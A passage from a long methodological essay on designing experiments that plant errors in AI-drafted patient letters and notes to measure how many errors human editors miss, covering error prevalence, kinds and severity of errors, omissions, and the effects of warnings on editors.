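That result suggests that a steady error rate makes people complacent whether it is high or low, which would be good news for anyone who wants to plant many errors. But the experiment divided only 24 people among four conditions, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Even the lower rate, two failures in 16 (12.5%), is far higher than the rate at which rare targets appear in visual search experiments.

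The 1993 study also found that when people had only the system to watch, they caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. A participant who has only a stack of drafts to edit is closer to that situation than a nurse who edits letters between phone calls, so an editing experiment may fail to produce complacency at any error rate. Giving participants a second task would help, as would keeping the error rate as steady as it is in the real system, since a changing rate could make people unusually alert.

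### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

The mammography experiment described earlier shows how hard it is to interpret a study with frequent errors. After ten correct suggestions, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave their radiologists 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The moderately experienced group did nearly as badly as the inexperienced one:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
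|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than more experienced ones to accept a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

*Augmentation or erosion?* objects that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. It adds that the AI was simulated and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. It concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but can't show how much this matters in routine screening.

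The high error rate probably didn't exaggerate the radiologists' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. If frequent errors put people on their guard, these radiologists had more reason to be suspicious than they would at work, and they still followed most of the wrong suggestions. They might have done even worse with rarer errors. The lack of consequences is more likely to have exaggerated the effect, because a radiologist with a real patient might have looked longer.

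The high error rate did make the estimates more precise. The 27 radiologists made 324 ratings with a wrong suggestion, equivalent to about 100 independent ratings if the within-person correlation was 0.2. If suggestions had been wrong in only 2% of cases, each radiologist would have needed to read 600 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions.

Dratsch and colleagues' experiment can't show whether starting with ten correct suggestions made the radiologists more trusting, because every participant received them. Testing that would require another group who saw a wrong suggestion straight away.

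### A model of how long to check

In Lijo's model, even a perfectly rational editor misses a larger share of errors as they become rarer, because it makes sense to spend less time looking. Missing a larger share is therefore not necessarily a failing, though the terms "prevalence effect" and "complacency" make it sound like one.

The model has five assumptions:

1. A draft has at most one error that matters.
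2. If there is an error, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with mean κ. After V minutes, the chance of having found it is 1 − e^(−V/κ), so the first minutes of checking are the most productive.
3. A corrected draft has no errors left.
4. The checker chooses V to minimise the total expected minutes, including the time that someone will later spend on an error that gets through.
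5. The checker decides on V in advance and sticks to it, rather than stopping at the first error.

Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error that the checker finds, and c the minutes that a missed error costs later. One more minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute later on average. For a checker who knows the true value of q, the best checking time is:

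V* = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below the threshold q†, the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with one that gets through. The threshold is then 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. Putting four different error rates into the formulas gives:

| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Errors missed | Drafts sent with an error |
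|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

The last column barely changes. The checker keeps looking until the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error has dropped to 0.85%, because further checking isn't worth it. With a better AI system, the checker reaches that point sooner, but the finished draft is just as likely to contain an error until the system's own error rate falls below that threshold.

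The third column matters more to a researcher. The same rational person would have a retention rate of 4% in an experiment with errors in 20% of drafts, and 42% in a job with errors in 2% of them. If people behave at all like this, a retention rate means very little unless it is reported with the prevalence of errors.

The flat escape rate depends on the assumptions, though. If checkers stop at the first error they find, 0.84% of drafts go out with an error when 2% had one at the start, and 0.60% when 30% did, so slightly more errors would get through when the drafts are better. The rate also changes if the curve for finding errors is different. In a short letter, checkers can run out of things to check. Someone who has compared all nine figures in a brief with the source has probably found any wrong figure, and more time won't help.

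Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, but it remains untested on people. The instructions told the reviewer to count looking up a figure as three minutes lost and letting an error through as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The reviewer was told the true error rate and checked more as it rose, but the increase was rarely gradual. At 2%, three-quarters of its reviews checked nothing. At 5%, 54% checked every line, and at 10% and above, all of them did. No errors got through when the reviewer checked every line, so the experiment couldn't properly test whether the escape rate stays flat.

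Contrary to the model's assumptions, people in an editing study also don't know the error rate unless they are told (a separate design choice), and they won't learn a low rate in a short session. If 2% of drafts contain an error, there is a 70% chance that 18 drafts in a row contain none. People's expectations will therefore come mostly from what they already believed about AI drafts.

Participants may also have little at stake. If a participant considers a missed error no worse than 30 minutes of trouble, the threshold for checking rises from 0.85% to 25%, so under the model it isn't worth checking at all at 20% prevalence. A laboratory retention rate could therefore be too low because errors are common or too high because missing them matters little to participants, and the two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

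### Designs that could settle it

A researcher can test whether prevalence affects editing by assigning it at random. Suppose each editor gets 40 drafts that the researcher has already checked and corrected. Two of the drafts contain a planted error in the low-prevalence group, and 20 do in the high-prevalence group. No draft has more than one planted error, so density stays the same.

The comparison should use only two test errors per editor. The researcher pairs each editor in one group with an editor in the other, draws two errors at random from a large bank, and plants them at the same places in both editors' drafts. Each editor in the high-prevalence group also gets 18 other errors, which are there only to change how many errors the editor expects. Since both groups get the same test errors, a difference between the groups can't come from one group getting easier ones.

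The places should vary from pair to pair, anywhere from the 11th draft to the 40th. If everyone in the low-prevalence group saw their first error in the 11th draft, the result would apply only to people who had just read ten good ones. Varying the place shows whether a longer run of good drafts makes people more likely to miss the first bad one. It also helps separate the effect of expectation from that of fatigue, which could affect the high-prevalence group more because its members have more errors to correct.

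The clean drafts are worth scoring too, because they show how often editors change correct facts. Researchers need that rate to tell a shift in criterion from a loss of sensitivity.

Such a study is affordable, though not cheap. It would need about 102 editors in each group, or roughly 8,200 reviews in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the retention rate from 45% to 60%, assuming a within-person correlation of 0.2. Showing that prevalence makes no real difference would take about 460 editors in each group, enough to estimate the difference to within five percentage points either way.

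If the two groups retained the test errors at nearly the same rate, researchers could reasonably plant errors in half of their drafts. If the low-prevalence group retained many more, a high-prevalence study could still show which of two ways of presenting a draft leads to fewer misses, provided the same one did better at both prevalences, but its retention rate wouldn't apply to an ordinary office. A third group at 20% would be worth the money because Biro and colleagues used about that prevalence, and a study at that level needs only a tenth as many reviews as one at 2%.

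## Which errors to plant and how severe to make them

A retention rate depends on which errors the researcher plants. Editors might correct nearly every misspelled drug name but overlook nearly every missing warning, so two studies with the same editors and the same number of errors could produce very different rates if one planted misspellings and the other removed warnings.

Errors that a researcher writes are easy to score and grade, but AI systems may rarely make them. Using errors from real AI output tests editors on the kind they face in practice, but these errors are messier, and one sentence may contain two.

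A reasonable compromise is to study natural errors first and recreate them in clean drafts. *ReXErr* roughly follows this approach. Three board-certified radiologists helped choose 12 kinds of error, partly from radiologists' comments on reports that an AI system had written. GPT-4o then rewrote real X-ray reports to include three of the 12 kinds. A clinician compared 100 altered reports with the originals and judged that 83 could plausibly have come from a person or an AI system. An experimenter would have to discard the other 17, because editors may notice an absurd error without checking anything.

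Other flaws in a draft can help an editor catch even a plausible error. In one of the altered reports, GPT-4o moved a breathing tube from 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm above the point where the windpipe divides, but left "4.3 cm" in the summary at the end. A reader could spot this contradiction without looking at the X-ray. The same report misspells "endotracheal" as "Endotrakheal", which might make an editor read the rest more carefully. These flaws matter less for *ReXErr*, whose purpose is to produce training data for software that corrects reports.

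### Six kinds of error

Most errors in a letter to a patient fit one of six kinds, which differ in what an editor needs in order to find them:

| Kind | Example | What the editor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The dose is 50 mg, but the notes have 5 mg | The notes |
| Invented content | "Your chest was clear when I listened to it", after a telephone appointment | The notes, and the patience to search them for something that isn't there |
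| Omission | The letter leaves out the advice to go to hospital if the leg swells | The notes, and a sense of what the letter should include |
| Contradiction | "Take it in the morning" in the first paragraph and "at bedtime" in the last | Only the letter to see the problem, but the notes to fix it |
| Outdated advice | A vaccination schedule that changed last year | Current guidance |
| Wrong tone | A breezy opening to a letter about suspected cancer | Judgment |

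Commercial note-taking tools have made errors like the invented chest examination. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three such tools described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations.

Some natural errors could belong to more than one kind. Fox and colleagues checked notes that clinicians had written and found cases where uncertainty had disappeared. For example, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. This could count as a wrong fact or as invented content, so the researcher needs a rule for such cases.

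Planting outdated advice tests what editors know as well as how carefully they check. An editor who doesn't know that the schedule changed can't correct the old advice, however closely they read, unless the researcher supplies the current guidance. Errors in tone have no single correct fix, so it is better to have raters score the tone of the whole letter than to include these errors in the retention rate.

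### Severity and detectability

Severity is how much harm an error does if it stays in the final text, and detectability is how easy the error is to find. People can easily confuse the two, because a tenfold overdose feels like something a careful reader would notice, even though it is only one extra zero on the page.

Suppose that editors miss 20% of the errors that are easy to find and 60% of those that are hard to find, and that severity makes no difference:

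| | Easy to find | Hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20% missed | 60% missed |
| Trivial | 20% missed | 60% missed |

If editors miss 20% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones, regardless of severity, a study that plants only obvious severe errors and subtle trivial ones will find that they miss 20% of severe errors and 60% of trivial ones. The researcher may wrongly conclude that editors concentrate on severe errors, because the study left out subtle severe errors, 60% of which the same editors would miss.

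Serious errors can be hard for peer reviewers to find. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing. On average, reviewers reported between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors, so they missed around 70%.

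Some major errors were harder to find than others, though. Reviewers most often reported a flaw in how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Because the reviewers wrote reports instead of editing the papers, an error they noticed but didn't think worth mentioning counts as a miss.

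### A crossed design

The solution is to plant errors in all four cells of the table, ideally using the same errors in both columns. For example, half of the editors could get notes with the correct dose on the first line, while the other half get notes where the dose appears only in a table on page four. Both halves edit the same letter, so the harm is the same and only the difficulty of finding the error changes. The researcher can do the same with the wrong entrance.

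The experiment could use 20 severe errors and 20 trivial ones, each with an easy and a hard version, and give each of 40 editors one error from each of the four cells. Under the same assumptions as before about how much editors and errors vary, the rate in each cell would have a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 20% from 60% but not 40% from 50%.

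Crossing all six kinds of error with severity and detectability would produce 24 cells, which is too many for most budgets. A researcher could start with wrong facts and omissions, since AI systems make both and either can be severe or trivial.

Fox and colleagues used a similar design to test whether AI systems can find omissions in clinical notes. They removed facts of three levels of importance and varied how much of each fact survived elsewhere in the note. The combinations were very uneven in number, with 85 complete removals of critical facts but only two cases in which a minor fact was removed from one place but still fully stated in another, because clinical notes seldom repeat minor facts. So in realistic text, severity and detectability tend to go together unless the researcher deliberately fills the rarer combinations. For 45 facts, the researchers made two versions of the note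 that differed in how much of the fact survived, which holds importance constant, as moving the dose to page four does.

An experiment also can't separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of the task if each kind appears in only one task. In the study of AI writing plans mentioned earlier, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write plans with a wrong step for analysing product reviews, a missing step for tidying up meeting minutes, and irrelevant steps for summarising a news story. Each draft followed its plan, so the error carried over into the text. If people overlooked the missing step most often, that might be because missing steps are hard to notice or because meeting minutes are dull. The drafts also differed in length, from 118 words for the news summary to 521 for the product reviews. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and make no claims about which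 kind of error is harder to find.

The 214 participants rated how ready each plan and draft was to use and wrote feedback, but they did not edit anything. The researchers compared the feedback with the list of planted errors. People who had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted fewer bad drafts than people who had to imagine one of its steps failing, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no such exercise.

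That result is hard to interpret because a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, reversed the order of the four groups. In that analysis, the people who had looked for assumptions were the least accurate. The comparison between drafts with and without errors also reversed, which suggests that one of the analyses may have swapped right and wrong answers. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise, but the evidence for it is weak until someone explains the reversal.

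### Omissions

Most studies should include omissions because AI systems make so many of them. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Yet none of the 12 kinds of error in *ReXErr* is a plain omission. The closest is a change from "present" to "absent", which still leaves a false sentence for the reader to check.

Omissions are also hard to plant. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their clean notes appeared in more than one place. They tried to remove a fact completely 126 times, and a panel of AI models rejected 55 of the attempts, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. In the letter, a researcher might delete the advice to go to hospital if the leg swells, but forget that the last paragraph begins, "If the swelling does take you to hospital, bring this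 letter." An editor could tell from that line that something is missing, and a patient would still get part of the warning.

#### What AI checkers miss

Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers the transcript of a consultation along with a note, and asked them to judge the note. They compared each checker's verdicts on a flawed note and on the same note without the flaw. Random guessing would rate the flawed note as worse 50% of the time, counting ties as half. The eight main checkers rated it as worse 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted.

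The researchers think omissions are harder for the model to catch because, unlike a false statement, an omission gives it nothing to look up in the transcript. If so, turning the missing content into something the model can check should help. They had an AI system list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that asked for the same steps flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones. Both methods did better than the ordinary checkers, none of which could usefully tell a note with an omission from a clean one on its own, but they still missed most of the omissions.

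Detection depended more on how much of the fact remained in the note than on how important the fact was. The best of the eight ordinary checkers picked out the flawed note 69% of the time when the fact was entirely missing and 53% of the time when the note restated it elsewhere. Its rate ranged from 68% for critical facts to 57% for minor ones.

Litvak also found that omissions made the test harder. AI models caught nearly all of the first set of errors. Later versions relied partly on deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

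But it isn't always clear that a reader could have found such an omission. One of the deletions that every system missed included a statement that the paper had reported all of its measures. A reviewer who has only the altered paper can't know that the statement existed, and some genuine papers never had one, though Litvak may be right that a careful reviewer would have asked about it. Missing this omission is a much smaller failure than missing a warning that is plainly in the notes. An editing experiment can avoid this problem by giving editors the source and planting only omissions that they can find by checking it.

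#### What people miss

It is less clear whether people share this weakness. Fox and colleagues did not test people, but they collected the published figures:

- In the study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, at between a quarter and a third of each.
- In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.
- Twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the missing words in reports, with an average of 61.8%.

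A missing word is easier to find than a missing fact, because it can leave a sentence that doesn't make sense. We therefore can't infer much from the 61.8% about how often an editor would notice that a whole warning was missing. Only Biro and colleagues directly compared omissions with other errors, and they planted just four errors in all. Fox and colleagues suggest that people don't share the machines' difficulty with omissions, but call the comparison "indicative only". Testing whether editors miss omissions more often than wrong facts would take a crossed study with many of each, matched for severity.

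Until then, researchers shouldn't use an AI checker to decide which errors are hard for people. It would probably rate nearly every omission as hard and most wrong facts as easy, and those labels would carry over into the study.

### Estimating the natural errors that remain

Software testers have long used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones are left. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 9 natural errors. If they found 60% of the natural errors too, there must have been 9 / 0.6 = 15 of them, so 6 remain. In general:

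estimated natural errors = natural errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

The error estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by tagging some, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch has tags. Their method works only if tagged fish are as easy to catch as the others.

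If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, the estimate of how many natural errors remain will be too low. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the planted errors and 9 natural ones. Applying the 60% rate to the natural errors gives a total of 15, with 6 remaining. But if the reviewers found only 30% of the natural errors, the total is 30, and 21 remain.

The mix of error types also matters. Suppose the reviewers found all 12 planted wrong facts but missed all 8 planted omissions. Then the 9 natural errors they found are probably all wrong facts, and there could be any number of natural omissions. Litvak considers estimating each type of error separately. For instance, if reviewers catch only 10% of one type, there are probably ten times as many errors of that type as they found. Litvak points out that this doesn't work for errors nobody ever catches, because the calculation would divide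 by zero.

Even when planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, 20 planted errors give only a rough estimate. Finding 12 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 39% to 78%, which would put the total number of natural errors between 12 and 23.

Anyone who applies a laboratory retention rate to real work assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If 1,000 real letters contain 100 errors, a retention rate of 45% suggests that 45 will reach patients. But if the natural errors are harder to find, the number will be higher.

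Some evidence from software testing suggests that planted errors are a useful substitute for real ones. In 2014, René Just and colleagues compared artificial bugs with real ones that developers had fixed. Sets of automated tests that caught more of the artificial bugs also tended to catch more of the real ones. This supports using planted errors to decide which of two checking methods is better, but the correlation doesn't show that artificial and real bugs are equally easy to catch.

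Fox and colleagues got a similar result when they tested their AI checkers on 261 notes from commercial tools, 87 of which contained a natural omission that a panel had verified. The cut-off scores they had chosen on planted omissions did not work for the natural ones. After they adjusted the cut-off, the single prompt that lists and checks facts still caught more omissions than the best ordinary checker, with half the false alarms. So the method that did better on planted errors also did better on natural ones, even though the rates changed. Both studies tested automated checks, and the same may not hold for people.

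### Checking the errors before the study

Before using the planted errors, a researcher should have other people grade their severity, confirm that editors could find them, and search the drafts for errors that were already there. The researcher should also write down the scoring rules before anyone edits a draft.

#### Grading severity

A panel of people who know the work should grade how much harm each error would do. They should see the wrong and correct wording, but not the researcher's estimate of how hard the error is to find. Otherwise, they may grade an obvious error as less harmful because they assume somebody would catch it.

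The panel needs written definitions of the grades. Two AI models graded the importance of clinical facts for Fox and colleagues without definitions, and they agreed only slightly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models reached 0.66 with definitions, although they graded a different set of facts.

The panel also needs time and the full case. A physician on the research team graded 24 facts in under eight minutes, without seeing the AI's grades, and agreed with only 3 of the AI's 15 "critical" grades. After reading the AI's reasons, the physician accepted five more. One was for the patient's frequent coughing, which seems minor alone but raises suspicion of a blood clot in the lung when combined with the calf findings. The AI's reasoning may also have swayed the physician, so it is better to give a panel enough time at the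 start than to show it someone else's grades afterwards.

#### Testing whether editors could find each error

Several experts should then search the drafts for errors, using the same sources that editors will have. The researcher should tell the experts that the drafts contain errors and give them as much time as they want. If the experts find an error, it is at least possible for an editor to find it.

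Discarding every error the experts miss would leave a set of errors that are easier to find than natural ones. The researcher can instead show the experts each error they missed and ask whether the sources prove it wrong. If they agree that the sources do, it is a hard error and belongs in the study. If they say the sources are ambiguous, the researcher should drop it.

This pilot can also check the labels for detectability. If experts find the dose error on page four as quickly as the one on line one, the "hard" label is wrong. A separate group of ordinary editors would give a better measure, since experts may find everything easy. The researcher shouldn't label errors as hard because editors missed them in the main study, since the finding that editors miss more of the hard errors would then be true by definition.

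#### Searching for natural errors

Drafts written by professionals can also contain errors. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations, and the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. These counts depend on how strict the models were, but even after repairs, 17 of the notes failed the strictest check.

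An AI checker later reported that one of the supposedly clean notes left out the patient's age, which was 74. The report seemed to be a false alarm until the physician confirmed that the age was missing. In an editing study, an editor who added the age would also have been counted as raising a false alarm.

The best way to search for omissions is probably to have two people each list the facts in the notes that the letter should contain, without looking at the letter, and then check the letter for each fact. The same approach helped the AI checkers. The two people should repeat the search after the researcher plants the errors, since changing one sentence can make it contradict another, as happened with the breathing tube.

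#### Fixing the scoring guide

For each error, the guide should give examples of a correction, a wrong fix and an acceptable deletion. The researcher can collect these from the pilot, which will include edits that nobody expected.

Omissions need particular care because an editor may only partly repair them. If the letter left out the advice to go to hospital when the leg swells, an editor might add "contact us if you have any concerns", but a patient with a blood clot might then wait until Monday to ring. The guide could require the edited letter to mention both the swelling and going to hospital, and count anything less as a retained error.

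Contradictions also need a scoring rule. An editor who notices that the letter contains both "in the morning" and "at bedtime" may make the two agree without checking the notes, and choose the wrong one. The scorer should record this as a wrong fix even though the contradiction is gone, because the wrong time now appears in both places.

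## Whether to warn participants

Once the errors and the scoring guide are ready, the researcher has to decide whether to tell the editors that a letter may contain a planted error. Editors who know this will probably look for the error, which they might not do if they thought they were trying out a new writing tool.

Some researchers would give no warning, because they want to know how carefully people edit when nothing prompts them to look for errors. Others would give a general warning like those on real products, so that the study matches the conditions in which people will use the drafts. A researcher can also tell participants that some drafts contain planted errors, which comes closest to measuring the best editing participants can do. Stating an error rate or flagging a particular passage falls between a general warning and full disclosure.

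| Level | Example wording | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | "Please edit these letters as you would at work." | How many errors do people leave in when nothing prompts them to look? |
| General warning | "AI-drafted text may contain mistakes. Please check it before sending." | How many do they leave in with the sort of notice a real product has? |
| Stated error rate | "About one in five of these letters contains a factual error." | Do people check more when they know that errors are common? |
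| Flagged passage | "This dose may not match the notes." | Can people correct an error once they know where to look, and do they still check the rest? |
| Full disclosure | "We put errors into some of these letters on purpose. Please find and correct them." | How many errors can people find when they are trying to? |

Suppose editors leave in 45% of the errors without a warning and 15% with full disclosure. Then about 30% of the errors are ones that people could correct but ordinarily don't, and another 15% are hard to find even for someone who is looking. An employer might reduce the first group by asking for more careful editing, but would probably need better drafts or better checking tools to reduce the second.

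Giving no warning isn't neutral if the product normally displays a notice, because removing the notice makes the study less like work. But seeing a notice for the first time in a one-hour study isn't much like seeing it every day for a year. Even with full disclosure, a participant who just wants to collect the fee may skim the letters.

### Better checking or more suspicion

A warning can lower the retention rate in two ways. It can make editors open the notes and compare them with the letter, which raises their sensitivity. Or it can make them quicker to change anything that looks doubtful, which only shifts their criterion.

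Here are two ways that a warning could raise the number of errors that Reviewer A, from the signal detection example, corrects from 14 to 17:

| | Wrong passages corrected | Correct passages changed | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 14 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Warned, and checks the notes | 17 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 3.28 | 0.60 |
| Warned, and only more suspicious | 17 of 20 | 11 of 80 | 2.13 | 0.03 |

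With the warning, the retention rate is 15% either way. The suspicious reviewer has corrected three more errors but also changed seven more correct passages, and some of those changes may have introduced errors.

Clean drafts show how a warning affects editors who have found nothing wrong. The correct passages in a draft with errors provide only some of this information, because an editor who has just found a wrong dose may start to doubt the rest of the letter. Clean drafts also keep the warning accurate. If every letter contained an error, "may contain mistakes" would be an understatement, and participants would soon notice.

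### What general warnings do

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), in which 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers to general-knowledge questions. Six answers were correct, six contained a minor falsehood and six a major one. With every answer, half the participants saw a notice modelled on ChatGPT's: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

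The notice increased the share of minor falsehoods that people rated as inaccurate from 25% to 32%, and the share of major ones from 48% to 57%. Their average rating of the correct answers barely changed (3.98 out of 5 without the notice and 4.00 with it). The notice seems to have helped people tell falsehoods from correct answers, since more suspicion alone should have lowered the ratings of correct answers too.

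I would not expect the same gain in letters, though, because some of the falsehoods were absurd. One of the major ones changed "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green", which an attentive reader can spot without checking a source. In a letter, "six months" and "six weeks" can be equally plausible, so the editor has to check the notes to know which is right. Two-thirds of the answers were also false, a far higher share than in most editing work. And the researchers told everyone in the study that the texts could include hallucinations, so the group without the notice may have been partly warned.

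The notice also did not significantly change how often people clicked "like" or "share" on false answers. A participant who is warned may likewise doubt a letter a little more and still send it.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found less consistent benefits. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information".

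The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's answer when it would help and when it wouldn't. The disclaimer made people better at telling these cases apart on the logic questions, but not on the jars. Another group saw the AI's uncertain words flagged with highlighting. On the logic questions, highlighting made people significantly better at rejecting bad advice. They also seemed to reject more good advice, though that difference could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures mostly reduce reliance on advice of every kind, which is close to a shift in criterion.

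They also suspect that a fixed disclaimer loses its effect over time, as people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. The experiment couldn't test this because each participant saw the disclaimer only four times. A researcher could test it by giving editors the same notice every day for a month and comparing the first week with the last.

A warning may work better when checking is easy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people and found that they relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The experiment didn't test a warning, but the result is a reason to keep the notes equally easy to open in every group. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the benefit of convenient notes for the benefit of a warning.

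#### Atlassian's "Early Draft" label

The software company Atlassian tested a label that doesn't mention errors. Its researchers gave 903 office workers a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk, and planted two flaws in it. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of requests. Some workers got a rough version, some got a version that AI had polished, and some got the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

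Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second than reviewers of the rough version. Atlassian says the label and the request "almost entirely" removed this effect. They also restored people's willingness to criticise and reduced the share who thought the proposal was nearly final from 37% to 21%.

This is Atlassian's account of its own experiment, and it gives relative differences without the underlying detection rates. The label and the request came together, so the request may have caused most of the difference. Atlassian also doesn't report a version without flaws, so we can't tell whether the label made people criticise everything more, which would have led them to flag more real flaws but also to object to more things that were fine. An AI model sorted the written answers, which may have added errors.

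Still, the result is a useful caution for anyone designing the no-warning condition. A file name such as "Letter_FINAL" could make editors less critical, and "draft 1" could make them more critical. Researchers should use the same labels in every group unless the study is testing the labels.

### Two trials with trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran two randomised trials in which physicians diagnosed invented patients with help from ChatGPT. In both, the researchers planted errors in the AI output and gave it to physicians with a good deal of training in how AI fails, though neither trial was a study of editing.

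The first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, and none did for the rest. The graders were physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in.

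| | Some recommendations wrong | No planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 73.3% | 84.9% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 76.1% | 90.5% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six cases, including the three in which both groups had correct advice. If both groups scored equally well on those three, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the other three. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the effect on a physician who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

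What the physicians knew about the errors is unclear. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's public registration, doesn't record what the researchers told them. The trial was "single-blind", but that doesn't show that the researchers withheld information from the physicians, because the protocol, also titled *Trust or Verify?*, uses the term to mean that the graders didn't know who was in which group.

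The training was a much stronger general warning than a line of small print, but the errors still hurt the physicians' performance a lot. All of the physicians were trained, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three recommendations were wrong for everyone. Half of the physicians also got a "nudge" that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation.

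According to the trial record from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three AI models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating determined the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge included an accuracy figure, which is a stated error rate, and a traffic light, which is a flag. The trial can't show which part was responsible, but the light could account for the whole difference because it was the only part that showed physicians which cases to doubt.

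The score includes the three cases with correct advice, so any harm the nudge did there was smaller than its benefit in the cases with wrong advice. But that balance depends on half the recommendations being wrong. If the nudge raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 4.8 points when it was right, the average gain across three cases of each would be 7.6 points. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, the same nudge would lower the average score by about 3.6 points. Separate results for the two kinds of case would show whether this is a real concern.

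It is hard to know how far either trial applies to editing. A physician can ignore a bad recommendation and work out the diagnosis from the case, while an editor has to find the wrong sentence and repair it. An editing tool with traffic lights would also depend on AI checkers, and the ones Fox and colleagues tested missed most omissions, so a letter with no flags might look safer than it is. To test this, a researcher could flag some wrong passages and some correct ones, leave other errors unflagged, and see whether editors catch fewer of the unflagged errors than they do in letters with no flags.

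### Stating an error rate

A stated error rate could affect how long people check, how suspicious they are, or both. Lijo tried to separate these effects in the experiment on AI reviewers described earlier. A reviewer given a false error rate of 3% let through errors it would have caught if given the true rate of 30%.

The false rate had its effect by reducing how much the reviewer checked. In 29 of 40 reviews with the false rate, the reviewer looked up no figures, whereas with the true rate it looked up at least one every time. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

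None of this is evidence about people, but a study of human editors can use the same method. Lijo could distinguish less checking from worse judgment because the software recorded every lookup. An editing study can record when each editor opens the notes and which page they read. If a warning makes editors open the notes more often and correct more errors without changing more correct text, it has probably improved their checking.

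### Withholding and lying

Lijo could give an AI reviewer a false error rate without much of an ethical problem, but giving one to a nurse would be a lie.

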